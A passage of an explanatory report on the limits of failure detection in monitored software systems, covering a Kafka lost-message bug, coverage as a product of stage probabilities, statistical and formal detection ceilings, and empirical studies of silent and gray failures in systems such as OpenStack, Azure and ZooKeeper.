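# What Limits the Detection of Failures by Monitoring Deployed Systems

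## The stages between a failure and an alarm

Monitoring means watching a deployed system, such as a database, a payment service or an AI assistant, so that its operators learn of failures in time to act. Operators collect measurements and records from the system, write rules for what counts as abnormal, and respond when a rule raises an alarm. They need monitoring because testing before release misses many faults. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) examined 119 bug reports from users of desktop and web applications and traced 70% of them to faults that in-house testing could hardly have revealed.

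Monitoring also lets failures through. There are several stages between a system failing and somebody acting on it, and a failure can be missed at any of them.

### A confirmed message that no longer exists

Kafka is a widely used system for passing messages between programs. A program hands over a message, several servers called brokers store copies, and Kafka answers "success" once enough of them have one. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, describe the guarantee: after a success response, at least a configured minimum number of copies exist, and in any other case the sender gets an error and can try again. A bug broke that guarantee. Wang, in *DelayedProduce may cause message lose during repeatly leader change*, a comment thread in Kafka's bug tracker, laid out how:

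1. Two brokers hold logs that end at position 50. Broker 1 is the leader, which accepts new messages, and broker 2 is the follower, which copies them.
2. Message "a" arrives. Broker 1 writes it at position 51 and holds back its answer until broker 2 has a copy.
3. Before broker 2 has copied it, the brokers swap roles. Broker 1, now the follower, cuts its log back to position 50 to match the new leader, which deletes "a". The unanswered request for "a" stays on broker 1's waiting list.
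4. The brokers swap back. Message "b" arrives, and broker 1 writes it at position 51, where "a" used to be.
5. Broker 2 copies "b". Both logs now reach position 51, so broker 1 answers every request that was waiting for that position: success for "b", and success for "a".

The sender of "a" has no reason to try again. Wang was replying to Xing Huang, a Kafka user whose team had reproduced the loss in a simulation. The team suspected, from its broker and client logs, that the same fault had caused a real loss of data. In a later comment, Huang thought that their leader had become a follower and then leader again within about two seconds. A request waits ten seconds by default, which is more than enough time for the false success to occur.

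Newer systems have similar problems. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, found that another messaging system could lose writes it had already confirmed, partly because it flushed data to disk every two minutes and confirmed writes before flushing them. Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) reports that this database also confirms transactions before flushing them when operators use the recommended settings, so crashes of several machines in quick succession can erase them. GitHub (2026) disclosed that on April 23 its merge queue, which combines proposed code changes in order, completed merges for some groups of more than one change but produced incorrect results.

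### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the Kafka case, the fault was code that left pending requests in place when a broker stopped being leader. The error was the request for "a" that was still waiting after "a" was gone. The failure occurred when Kafka sent the success response.

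A fault can lie dormant for a long time, as this one did whenever the leader did not change. Errors can also disappear without harm, such as when the system overwrites the bad data before using it or when a spare copy masks the error. The number of faults in a system is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures, which monitoring has to catch.

Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against what the system is for, which may differ from its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail its users, and a monitor built from the specification has no rule for that case. Avižienis and colleagues also point out that the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. For a shop that sends its orders through Kafka, the lost message is an external fault that may lead to a missing order. The customer can then notice the missing order, even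 though the loss wasn't visible at Kafka's own interface.

### What a monitor has to work with

A monitor is any rule, program or person that reads observations of a running system and decides whether to raise an alarm. It mostly reads telemetry, the data a system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for collecting telemetry, distinguishes the main forms. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate or the load on a processor. A log is a timestamped message from part of the system. A trace records the path of one request through the services that handle it, and consists of spans, one for each operation.

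None of this guarantees a signal, meaning an observable difference between a failing run and a healthy one in the available data. (OpenTelemetry's *Signals* instead uses the word for categories of telemetry, so a log counts as a signal even if it looks the same whether or not the system is failing.) The primer gives the example of an online shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. It also lists typical contents of a span, such as the request method, the page address and a status code of 200, which means success. Those fields would look the same whichever shoes ended up in the cart.

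To detect an output that looks valid but is wrong, a monitor needs an oracle, a source of the right answer to compare it with. Gazzola and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns a city's ZIP code. Any monitor can detect an error message, and a simple format check can detect a malformed code. But if the function returns a valid ZIP code for a different city, a monitor can detect the mistake only by checking something like a postal directory.

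### Who can notice a failure

Gazzola and colleagues sort failures by whether the system itself detects them and whether a user with no special knowledge of the system would notice them.

| Kind | System detects it | User notices it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaled | Yes | Yes | A window warns that the program must close because of a memory problem |
| Unhandled | No | Yes | The program crashes |
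| Silent | No | No | A flight simulator models the flight conditions imprecisely |
| Self-healed | Yes | No | A storage system covers for a broken machine with a spare copy |

Signaled and unhandled failures are easy to detect, since an error message or a dead process is itself a signal. Self-healed failures are harmless to the user but matter more to the operator. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system that masks the failure of its parts can hide the gradual loss of its spares until none remain. Practical designs therefore detect and report such failures even while masking them.

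The remaining failures, just over half of those that Gazzola and colleagues classified, are silent. This report follows Lou and colleagues in calling a failure silent when the system keeps running and gives no explicit error signal. Older work by Avižienis and colleagues instead uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no service at all, which a monitor can usually detect because the messages stop. The two newer definitions also do not match exactly. For example, a page of garbled text that any visitor would spot, on a server that reports no error, is a silent failure by the definition of Lou and colleagues but does not fit neatly into any row of the table.

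Whether a failure is silent also depends on where it is observed from. Kafka's false success was silent to both the sender and the broker, but less so to Huang's team, who had the logs from both sides and a reason to read them together.

### Four stages and their product

For monitoring to catch a failure, four things have to happen in order:

- the failure changes something observable;
- the change enters a record;
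- a monitor flags the record;
- someone acts on the alarm.

Detection coverage is the share of all failures that make it through, and it is a product of conditional probabilities:

coverage = P(observable) × P(recorded | observable) × P(flagged | recorded) × P(acted on | flagged)

The term P(flagged | recorded) is the share of recorded failures that the monitor flags. Avižienis and colleagues similarly define the coverage of a fault-tolerance technique as the probability that the technique works given that the fault or error has occurred.

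The product is exact even if the stages are not independent, because each stage can only pass on failures it received from the one before. But each factor must be measured on the failures that reach that stage. Suppose a team crashes some servers on purpose and finds that 95% of these crashes set off an alarm. The rate may be much lower for subtler failures that were also recorded, and in that case the team will overestimate its coverage if it uses 0.95 for all recorded failures.

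Some invented numbers show how the losses build up.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left out of 1,000 failures | Coverage if this stage alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes something observable | 0.6 | 600 | 50% |
| Enters a record | 0.8 | 480 | 38% |
| A monitor flags it | 0.7 | 336 | 43% |
| Someone acts | 0.9 | 302 | 34% |

Each stage passes on most of the failures that reach it, but 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 is about 0.30, so about 70% of failures get no response. A perfect detector, which flags every recorded failure and no healthy case, would raise coverage only to 43%. Of every 1,000 failures, 400 would still change nothing observable, another 120 would leave no record, and 48 would set off an alarm that nobody acts on. Perfect recording and response as well would raise coverage to 60%, but no further, because the remaining 400 failures produce nothing to record.

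Perfecting a stage that passes a share p of failures multiplies coverage by 1/p, so perfecting the weakest stage raises it the most. In this example, that is the first stage. The 50% in its row is probably too high, though, because it assumes that the 400 newly visible failures would pass the later stages at the same rate as the others. Failures that used to show no outward sign may well be harder to flag.

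The 60% is a rough version of a detection ceiling, which is the largest share of failures that any monitor could catch from a given set of observations at a given false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the monitor flags. The definition has to fix this rate because a monitor could catch every failure by flagging every case.

A ceiling depends on the set of observations used, and new observations can move it. A Kafka sender that looks only at response codes cannot tell a lost message from a stored one, whatever rule it uses. If it also tries to read each message back later, it will find that the lost one is missing. Lou and colleagues describe users of the database HBase who found a bug in a similar way, when two commands that should have agreed returned different sizes for the same files. The first factor in the product therefore depends on both the system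 and what its operators choose to look at.

Added observations can also miss failures. In the NATS case, a check one second after the confirmation would presumably find the message, because it is lost only in a later crash.

### Late detection and no detection

The four-stage product leaves out time, which can matter as much to an operator as coverage. Detection delay, T, is the time, or the number of requests, between the start of a failure and its detection. It is infinite for a failure that nobody ever detects. Coverage by a deadline t is then P(T ≤ t), which rises with t and levels off at the share of failures that somebody eventually detects. One arrangement might catch 20% of failures within an hour and 30% within a year. An average delay can only include failures with a finite T, so it can be short even when most failures go undetected.

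Delay in detecting a silent failure matters because the failure often keeps doing damage. Lou and colleagues give the example of a file system that is supposed to keep several copies of each file but silently keeps too few. The longer it runs, the more new files are at risk. In one MongoDB case, the database ignored its configured limit on cache memory. The failure began when the cache first exceeded the limit, but it took a while to cause a performance problem that users could notice. By contrast, users of Cassandra, another database, stopped a migration early because they saw deletion markers in data from which they had never deleted anything.

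The delay starts only when the fault causes a failure. The same study mentions a bug in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, that went undiscovered for six years. Only an unexpected change to a server's clock could trigger it, and this never happened in the tests or in most installations. For most of those six years the bug was dormant, so there was no failure for a monitor to detect.

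A late detection still leaves a date and a bug report. Lou and colleagues acknowledge a survival bias in their collection, since it includes only failures that someone noticed. In 34 of the reports, users explained clearly how they had noticed the failure, and each time it was through a side effect, such as an error in a different request or a strange log entry. A failure produces no report if it has no such side effect or if nobody looks at the ones it has. Until someone notices it, a failure that someone will find next year looks the same as one that nobody will ever find.

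## What no monitor can detect from a given set of observations

A better monitor can catch a missed failure only if the records contain some sign of it. Statisticians calculate an upper limit on the detection rate by comparing how often each observation occurs in healthy and in failing cases. Computer scientists compare the sequences of events that a system can produce to determine whether a monitor can ever be certain that something went wrong.

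### The total variation bound

Suppose a monitor receives one observation x for each request, such as a response time, a log entry or everything the system recorded about the request. Let P₀ be the distribution of x over healthy requests and P₁ its distribution over failing ones. Whatever its method, the monitor flags some set A of observations and ignores the rest. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), the probability that it flags a healthy request, and its detection rate is P₁(A), the probability that it flags a failing one. P₁ includes failures that left no trace in the record, so the detection rate covers the first three of the four stages, up to the point where someone has to act.

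The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set:

TV = maximum over all sets A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The gap for the monitor's own set cannot exceed the largest gap, so

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

The bound holds however the monitor chooses A, whether by a fixed threshold, a machine-learning model or an engineer reading logs by eye. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents the same limit in terms of errors: any test must sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a real case, unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

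For example, suppose a log records only whether each request was slow, and that 1% of healthy requests and 30% of failing ones are slow. TV is then 0.29. A monitor that flags every slow request has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 30% of failures, the most the bound allows at that rate. The other 70% of failures have the same log entry as 99% of healthy requests.

### The Neyman-Pearson ceiling

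The bound is often very loose. A 1933 result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives the exact maximum detection rate. Among all tests that keep the false-alarm rate within a given limit, the one with the highest detection rate flags the observations with the largest likelihood ratio, P₁(x)/P₀(x).

Flagging an observation x adds P₀(x) to the false-alarm rate and P₁(x) to the detection rate. The best strategy is to flag observations in decreasing order of the ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) until the false-alarm rate reaches its allowed limit. If always flagging the next observation would exceed the limit, the monitor can flag it at random some of the time.

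The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the ROC curve as the best detection rate any predictor could achieve at each false-alarm rate, and shows that likelihood ratio tests trace it out. More often, people use "ROC curve" for the performance of one classifier as its threshold varies. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with $f$-Divergences* (2025) explains that no classifier's curve can exceed the limit that Neyman and Pearson found.

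Suppose x is a response time, rescaled so that healthy requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Failing requests follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 1. The likelihood ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which rises with x, so the best test flags every response time above some threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean for failing requests, so the test detects 9% of them. The total variation distance is 0.383, so the bound on the detection rate is 39%.

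| False-alarm rate | Total variation bound | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38% | 2% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 43% | 26% |
| 10% | 48% | 39% |
| 31% | 69% | 69% |

The two columns match only at a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the means, where the monitor flags 31% of healthy requests. When failures are rare, few operators could tolerate that many false alarms. At the lower rates they can tolerate, the total variation distance is a poor guide to what a monitor could achieve.

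The maximum detection rate rises if a failure persists and the monitor can combine several readings. Averaging n independent readings leaves the shift unchanged but divides the spread by √n. With four readings, the best test at a 1% false-alarm rate detects 37% of failures, and with sixteen it detects 95%. However, collecting more readings delays detection. Averaging is also usually less effective than these figures suggest because consecutive readings are rarely independent. For example, one busy minute can slow many requests at once. Extra readings don't help if P₀ and P₁ are identical.

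### Failures that look exactly like health

Now suppose that a share q of failures produces observations with the same distribution as healthy requests. The monitor flags these failures at its false-alarm rate, because it has no basis for treating them differently. At best it flags all the other failures, so

detection rate ≤ (1 − q) + q × false-alarm rate

In the previous section's invented example, 40% of failures changed nothing observable. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor can detect at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 60.4%, of failures. The extra 0.4 percentage points are due to chance, because the monitor flags about four of the 400 invisible failures for the same reasons it flags healthy requests. An engineer who investigates those four with the same records will find nothing wrong and will probably close the alarms as false.

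This ceiling can be reached only if the monitor detects every other failure. If the other failures produce only the one-standard-deviation shift described above, the best test detects 9.2% of them, and the ceiling falls to 0.6 × 9.2% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 6%.

However, silent failures "look exactly like health" only if each observation occurs equally often in them and in healthy requests. A failure with no symptoms of its own can still break this condition if it happens in unusual circumstances. In the Kafka case, the false success response looked like a real one, but it could occur only after a broker had lost and regained leadership in quick succession. A monitor with access to the broker's role changes could flag every message pending during one. Many of those alarms would be false, but the monitor would do better than chance.

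The formula does not give the value of q. Operators cannot count these failures from records in which the failures look healthy, so they have to estimate q from another source.

### Why later analysis cannot restore what was not observed

A cleverer analysis of the same data cannot get past these ceilings, because anything computed from x contains no more information than x does about whether the request failed. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory.

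Analyzing the observations cannot raise the ceiling on detection. Suppose an analysis turns each observation x into a score g(x), and a monitor flags the requests whose scores fall in some set B. This is the same as flagging the set of observations x for which g(x) is in B, so the ceiling for x already applies. The ceiling also holds if the analysis includes random steps, as long as the randomness is unrelated to whether the request failed.

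Processing can easily lower the ceiling, however. Suppose the operators save space by storing only whether each response time was above 0.5. The total variation distance stays at 0.383, because the shares of healthy requests and failures above a threshold differ most at 0.5. But 31% of healthy requests are now recorded as "high", and a monitor can't tell the "high" entries apart. To keep to a 1% false-alarm rate, it can flag only about 3% of them, at random, which detects 2.2% of failures. With the original response times it could have detected 9.2%, and no analysis can recover the difference once the operators have deleted them.

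Outside knowledge can still help a monitor get closer to its ceiling. Take the function from the previous section that returned a valid ZIP code for the wrong city. If the log contains both the city and the ZIP code, the ceiling is 100%, because healthy operation never produces a mismatched pair. A monitor without a postal directory falls short only because it has no way to identify the mismatched pairs. If the log contains only the ZIP code, the directory is little use, because the same ZIP code would be correct for a customer who asked about the other city. In that case the operators need to log the city as well.

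### Diagnosability

The statistical limits depend on probabilities, which the designers of a new system seldom know. The theory of discrete-event systems does not need probabilities. It describes a system as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another, where an observer can see only some of the events. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) reports that early work on diagnosability dealt with faulty states. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) introduced the version based on sequences of events.

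A system is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of steps after any hidden fault, an observer can be certain that a fault has occurred. The observer can be certain once every run that fits the visible events so far contains a fault.

Here is a small machine that stores data but sometimes skips a write.

| State | Event | Visible | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | request | Yes | Received |
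| Received | store | No | Stored |
| Received | skip | No | Skipped |
| Stored | ok | Yes | Idle |
| Skipped | ok | Yes | Idle |

Researchers in this field would call the skipped write a fault. In the terms of the previous section, it is an error, and the failure occurs when the machine answers "ok". The visible record is "request, ok, request, ok" however many writes the machine has skipped. Every run with a skip therefore has the same record as a run in which the machine stored everything. Waiting longer does not distinguish the two runs, so the machine is not diagnosable for any D.

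Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that an error-free monitor exists if and only if the system is diagnosable. Suppose a monitor always raises an alarm within D steps of a fault and never raises a false alarm. If a faulty run and a fault-free run had the same visible record D steps after the fault, the monitor would have to produce the same output for both, and it would be wrong about one of them.

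Now suppose the machine reads each item back after answering "ok" and reports "found" if the item is there and "missing" if not. The record "request, ok, missing" can occur only after a skip. The two events after the skip are "ok" and "missing", so the machine is diagnosable with D = 2.

The read-back has to follow every write. If the machine can omit it, some skips will never show. If the machine can delay it for any finite time, every skip will show eventually, but no D is large enough for all runs. Bollig gives an example of this second case, in which an observer always detects an error eventually but there is no limit on the wait. The read-back results also have to reach the observer. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) uses a definition of diagnosability that lets the same event produce different observations on different occasions.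 Under that definition, the machine is no longer diagnosable if the log can drop any number of read-back results.

Whether a failure can be detected also depends on how operators combine their observations. Suppose a client logs ten confirmed writes and the server logs nine stored ones. Neither log shows a failure by itself, because all ten writes could have succeeded as far as the client can tell, and the client could have sent only nine requests as far as the server can tell. Someone who has both logs can see that a write is missing. Bollig treats detection without shared logs as a separate property, codiagnosability, which requires that at least one observer can detect the fault alone.

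Designers who have a model of a system can check its diagnosability before deploying it. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) describes a 1995 method that could take time exponential in the size of the model, and later methods that take polynomial time. The later methods run two copies of the model side by side, match their visible events, and look for a pair of runs that stay matched indefinitely even though only one contains a fault.

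If the check finds such a pair, the remedy may be to change the system itself, as the read-back does. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) warn that designing the controller and the diagnostic part separately may affect how diagnosable the system is, and they propose designing the two together.

Diagnosability is all-or-nothing, so a system that isn't diagnosable may still be possible to monitor well. Suppose that once in a million writes, a slow copy makes a stored item read as "missing", and the machine never reads the item again. The machine is then no longer diagnosable, because "missing" no longer proves that it skipped a write. But a monitor that flags every "missing" would still detect every skip, with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which most operators would gladly accept.

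### Monitorability

Even when a monitor can see every event, it has only a finite record, which may not be enough to settle whether a property that refers to an indefinite future holds. Researchers in runtime verification, who build monitors from formal specifications, study which properties a finite record can settle.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* allows a monitor three verdicts. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the record could satisfy the property, "true" if every continuation would satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

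No monitor can determine from a finite record whether a system satisfies the property "every request is eventually answered". A request that has been waiting for an hour may still be answered, so the record does not refute the property. Even if the system has answered every request so far, the next one may wait forever, so the record does not confirm the property either. Under the standard definition, which Pnueli and Zaks introduced in 2006, a property is monitorable if every finite record has some continuation that would lead to a definite verdict. This property is not monitorable because the verdict stays "inconclusive" however long the record grows.

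Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. "Every request is answered within 30 seconds" is false as soon as one request has waited longer than that, whatever happens afterwards. It is therefore a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in a finite record, and Bollig proves that all safety properties are monitorable. The monitor still cannot confirm the property while the system keeps running, because the next request might be late. It also needs a clock, and Bauer and colleagues extend their method to timed properties like this one.

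The deadline also changes what counts as a failure. An answer after 31 seconds violates the new property even though it satisfies the original one. With a longer deadline, the monitor flags fewer slow answers as failures but takes longer to report a request that will never be answered.

The usual theory of monitorability assumes that the monitor sees every event and that anything could happen next. Knowing more about the system can let a monitor reach a verdict from a record that would otherwise be inconclusive. For example, if a server never answers a request after the connection closes, a monitor that sees the connection close with a request unanswered can conclude that "every request is eventually answered" is false, without needing a deadline.

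Monitorability is a weaker guarantee than diagnosability. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) discusses the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". It is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because a failure event could still occur at any time and show that the property is violated. But a run in which neither failure nor success ever occurs also violates the property, and the monitor never reports it. Stricter definitions exclude this property, but Aceto and colleagues found none that is generally accepted. Operators told that a property is monitorable should therefore ask which violations the monitor is certain to catch.

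A monitor can be useful even for a property that is not monitorable. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) studies how to verify such properties partially. An example is the property "the first backup succeeds, or infinitely many later backups succeed". The monitor can confirm this property as soon as the first backup succeeds, but if that backup fails, no finite record can show whether the property holds.

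The theory also requires verdicts to be final, but ordinary alerts need not be. For example, an alert might start when a request has waited 30 seconds and clear when the answer arrives. An operator may well want this alert, even though it can't prove whether the request will eventually be answered.

### When the model is wrong

All these results assume a fixed set of observations and a correct model of the system. Adding an observation can change any of them, as the read-back did for diagnosability. An incorrect model can make the limits look looser or tighter than they are.

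For the statistical ceilings, the model consists of P₀ and P₁. Operators can estimate P₀ from ordinary traffic, although the estimate goes out of date as traffic changes and includes any failures that nobody noticed. P₁ is harder to estimate because operators have examples only of failures that someone found. These are likely to be more visible than the rest, a survival bias that also affected the bug reports Lou and colleagues collected. A ceiling calculated from known failures is therefore probably too high.

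A diagnosability model can leave out runs that happen in practice. In the storage machine's model, the read-back always goes to the disk. If a cache returns the data instead, the machine can report "found" after skipping the write, and an operator who trusts the model will take that report as proof that the data is safe. A model can also include runs that never happen, as Bollig notes abstract models often do. A designer may then conclude that a fault is undetectable even though no real healthy run could produce the same record as a faulty one.

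Monitorability takes the property itself for granted. If the specification mentions only a deadline, wrong answers that arrive on time will pass.

Proving that error-free detection is impossible doesn't always require a full model of the system. If two real runs produced identical records and only one of them failed, no monitor that relies on those records alone can be error-free.

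## How software failures lose their error signal, and how many do

The ceilings in the previous section depend on how many failures look like normal operation, which operators can learn only by measuring. Researchers have tried to measure this by reading bug reports and by planting bugs in working systems. Their results range from 8.5% of failures without a serious log entry to about 95% of faults without an explicit log entry. Part of the spread arises because software can lose the error signal at several points between a faulty line of code and the user, and the teams looked at different points.

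### Faults that run and do no harm

A faulty line of code causes a failure only if the program executes the line, the line puts the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state reaches the output. Jeffrey Voas, a software testing researcher, called these steps execution, infection and propagation. The chance of a failure in any one run is the product of their probabilities:

P(failure) = P(execution) × P(infection | execution) × P(propagation | infection)

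*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses a short function to show how a fault can stay hidden. The function should add 2 to its input, but a faulty line multiplies it by 3. For positive inputs, a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4.

| Input | Value after the faulty line | Correct value there | Function returns | Correct result |
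|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

With an input of 1, the faulty line runs but happens to produce the right value, so there is no infection. Real bugs behave like this too. One in Commons Math, a Java library, multiplied each squared residual (the squared gap between a model and a data point) by its weight instead of dividing by it. The result is still correct if every weight is 1, so the bug never affects someone who uses no other weights.

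Faulty code often runs without producing a wrong value. Jahangirova and colleagues generated tests for methods that contained real bugs from six Java projects. In 119,362 of 258,372 runs, or 46%, the faulty code ran and left every value correct. A monitor has no failure to detect in these runs, because the service behaves correctly. But a long record of correct runs is weak evidence that the code is sound, because a different input may be enough to cause a failure.

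### Errors that vanish before the output

With an input of 5, the faulty line corrupts the program's state by producing 15 instead of 7. Both numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the function still returns the right answer. In general, the wrong value and the right one differ by 2(x − 1), which is a multiple of 4 whenever x is odd. For positive inputs, the function therefore returns the right answer exactly when x is odd.

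This is called failed error propagation. It can happen wherever a step turns several states into the same one, such as rounding a number or comparing it with a threshold. If the function returned only whether its result was at least zero, even the input 4 would give the correct output. A check directly after the faulty line would catch the error for both 4 and 5, but no check on the output can detect a difference that the later step has removed.

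The longer the path from the fault to the output, the more chances there are for this to happen. In the tests of single methods, Jahangirova and colleagues found no real bug whose error vanished on the way out. Often there was hardly any way to go: in 35% of the methods, the fix changed a return statement or added a condition that ended the method early. They then ran a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript code. Its faulty and corrected versions differed as follows in 528 runs:

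- In 424 runs, the output was different.
- In 60 runs, the program's state was wrong at some point but the output was correct.
- In the other 44 runs, there was no difference at all.

The error disappeared in 60 of the 484 runs that had one, or 12%. In 52 of those 60, it was still present when the faulty method finished and disappeared later in the program.

All 60 runs that lost their error came from four bugs, and one bug accounted for 41 of them, so the 12% is not a typical rate for a bug. Another of the four lost its error in 8 of 15 runs, while 18 other bugs never did. The test files, which came from popular JavaScript projects, triggered only 22 of the 132 bugs available. Earlier studies reported rates from 7.4% to 78%, but some included runs without any infection, and the 78% came from 12 faults in a single C program.

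Studies that use artificial bugs may overestimate how often errors are masked. When Jahangirova and colleagues replaced the real bugs in single methods with small automatic changes to the code, the error disappeared before leaving the method in just under 4% of runs, compared with none for the real bugs.

An error that vanishes completely is harmless to the user, but one that stays in stored data after the request that caused it is over is more troublesome. Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019), in *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, planted 911 bugs, one at a time, in OpenStack, a system for running clouds of virtual machines. They sent it a standard series of requests with the bug switched on, then repeated the series on new virtual machines, disks and networks with the bug switched off. Of the bugs that caused a failure, 7.5% left OpenStack failing in the second series too. To fix these failures,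 they had to restart the platform and restore its database from a backup.

### Errors that handlers discard

Software sometimes detects an error and then throws the information away. In many programming languages, code reports an error by raising an exception, which interrupts the current operation and passes up through the calling code until a handler catches it. The handler might retry the operation or tell the user. If the handler is empty, programmers say it swallows the exception. The program then carries on as though the operation had succeeded, and the code further up receives a normal result.

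Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple testing can prevent most critical failures*, studied 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed systems. Some of these were catastrophic, meaning most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had mishandled an error that was not fatal in itself. In 35%, the mistake was a simple bad practice, such as an empty error handler. These failures were obvious by the end, but the original error came earlier, when there was less damage to undo, and handling it properly might have prevented the rest.

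Functions can also report trouble through their return value, which the calling code then has to check. One bug that Cotroneo and colleagues planted in OpenStack made a database function return nothing instead of the record for a new virtual machine. The calling code did not check for this, and the virtual machine ended up in the wrong state, but OpenStack logged no error. The researchers searched the logs by hand and found one suspicious warning, which had nothing to do with databases.

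In other cases the program skips a step, so no exception is raised. Another planted bug removed the call that attaches a virtual disk to a virtual machine. OpenStack reported no error because it never attempted the operation, and no later step checked whether the disk was there. Of the 41 failures in the experiment that left no serious log entry, 18 came from missing calls such as this and 11 from wrong return values.

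A handler can also report an error but lose its cause, for example by catching an exception that reads "disk full" and raising a new one that reads "request failed". An operator then has to work out what went wrong. The cause is also harder to find when an error appears far from the bug or after a long delay. In the OpenStack experiment, 37.5% of failures spread beyond the component with the bug, and in 68.3% of those a different component reported the problem. When OpenStack returned an error only after its resources were in a wrong state, the median delay was between 93 and 168 seconds, depending on which component contained the bug. By then, an operator would be looking at a later request, often to another part of the system. When an error came back without any earlier sign of trouble, the median delay was about 0.2 seconds or less.

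### Gray failure

Many systems have a failure detector that checks whether each component is working and triggers a repair if not. The detector can report a component as healthy while the programs that depend on it are failing. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) call this a gray failure, which they define as a case where at least one application finds the system unhealthy but the system's own observer finds it healthy.

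| | Application finds no problem | Application finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds no problem** | Normal operation, or a fault too minor to notice | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, such as a crash |

Huang and colleagues describe a case from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which a fault such as a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. Azure's management software monitored each virtual machine through heartbeats, short, regular messages confirming that it was running. Each virtual machine sent its heartbeats to an agent on the same physical computer, and the agent forwarded them. The heartbeats kept arriving because they never used the broken connection, so the management software took no action until a customer reported the problem.

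Gray failure can turn a safety measure into a weakness. Large data centers connect their servers through several core switches, so that if one stops, traffic takes another route. A switch that silently drops some packets has not stopped, so traffic keeps flowing through it. If a request involves m back-end servers, and the network picks one of n switches at random for each, the chance that the request uses the bad switch is

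1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If a request contacts 100 servers, each through one of 16 switches chosen at random, the chance that it crosses a particular bad switch at least once is 99.8%, so one bad switch can slow down nearly every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is bad. If each has an independent 1% chance of dropping packets, the chance that at least one does is 4% with 4 switches and 15% with 16.

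Automatic repair can also make failures worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug in its resource reporting hid this from the manager that assigned new data. The manager kept sending data until the server crashed. After a restart the server appeared healthy, so the manager sent more data and the server crashed again. A detector eventually took it out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers and caused some of them to crash repeatedly in the same way. Virtual machines had been getting errors from the storage service well before the storage side detected a problem.

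In both incidents, the applications had an error signal, but the part of the system responsible for repairs was monitoring something else. Gray failure is therefore easier to detect than an error that vanishes, since operators can catch it by collecting observations closer to those of the users. This mismatch also explains some disputes between teams. If a virtual machine crashes because it cannot reach its disk over the network, a detector that monitors only the machine will attribute the crash to the machine, and the team responsible for it may have no evidence to the contrary.

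Huang and colleagues, judging from their experience at Azure, write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They give no count.

### A broken promise with no error anywhere

In a gray failure, at least one application has direct evidence of the problem, such as a timeout. Some failures produce no such evidence. Lou and colleagues give an example from ZooKeeper, the coordination service from the first section. A program can store a small record called an ephemeral node in ZooKeeper, and ZooKeeper is supposed to delete it once the program's session ends. Other programs use these records to find out which members of a group are still running.

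In one production failure, a Kafka consumer, a program that reads messages, crashed. Its session ended, but its ephemeral node remained in ZooKeeper. Kafka clients that requested the consumer's details from ZooKeeper still received them and kept trying to connect to a program that was no longer running.

ZooKeeper answered each of these queries correctly, given the data it held. The failure was a deletion that never happened, which raised no exception. The clients did have failed connections, but those pointed to the crashed consumer, which really was down. To identify the failure, someone would have had to compare the list of ephemeral nodes with the list of live sessions.

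Other bugs have broken the same promise in different ways:

- ZooKeeper deleted a session's nodes and then removed the session. A request that arrived between those two steps could create a new node, which nothing would later delete.
- ZooKeeper marked a transaction as processed before it had updated the sessions. A snapshot saved in between could lack the update, so the node was still there when ZooKeeper recovered from that snapshot.
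- A server failed while reading an update, and its error handler did not reset the marker for the last transaction processed.
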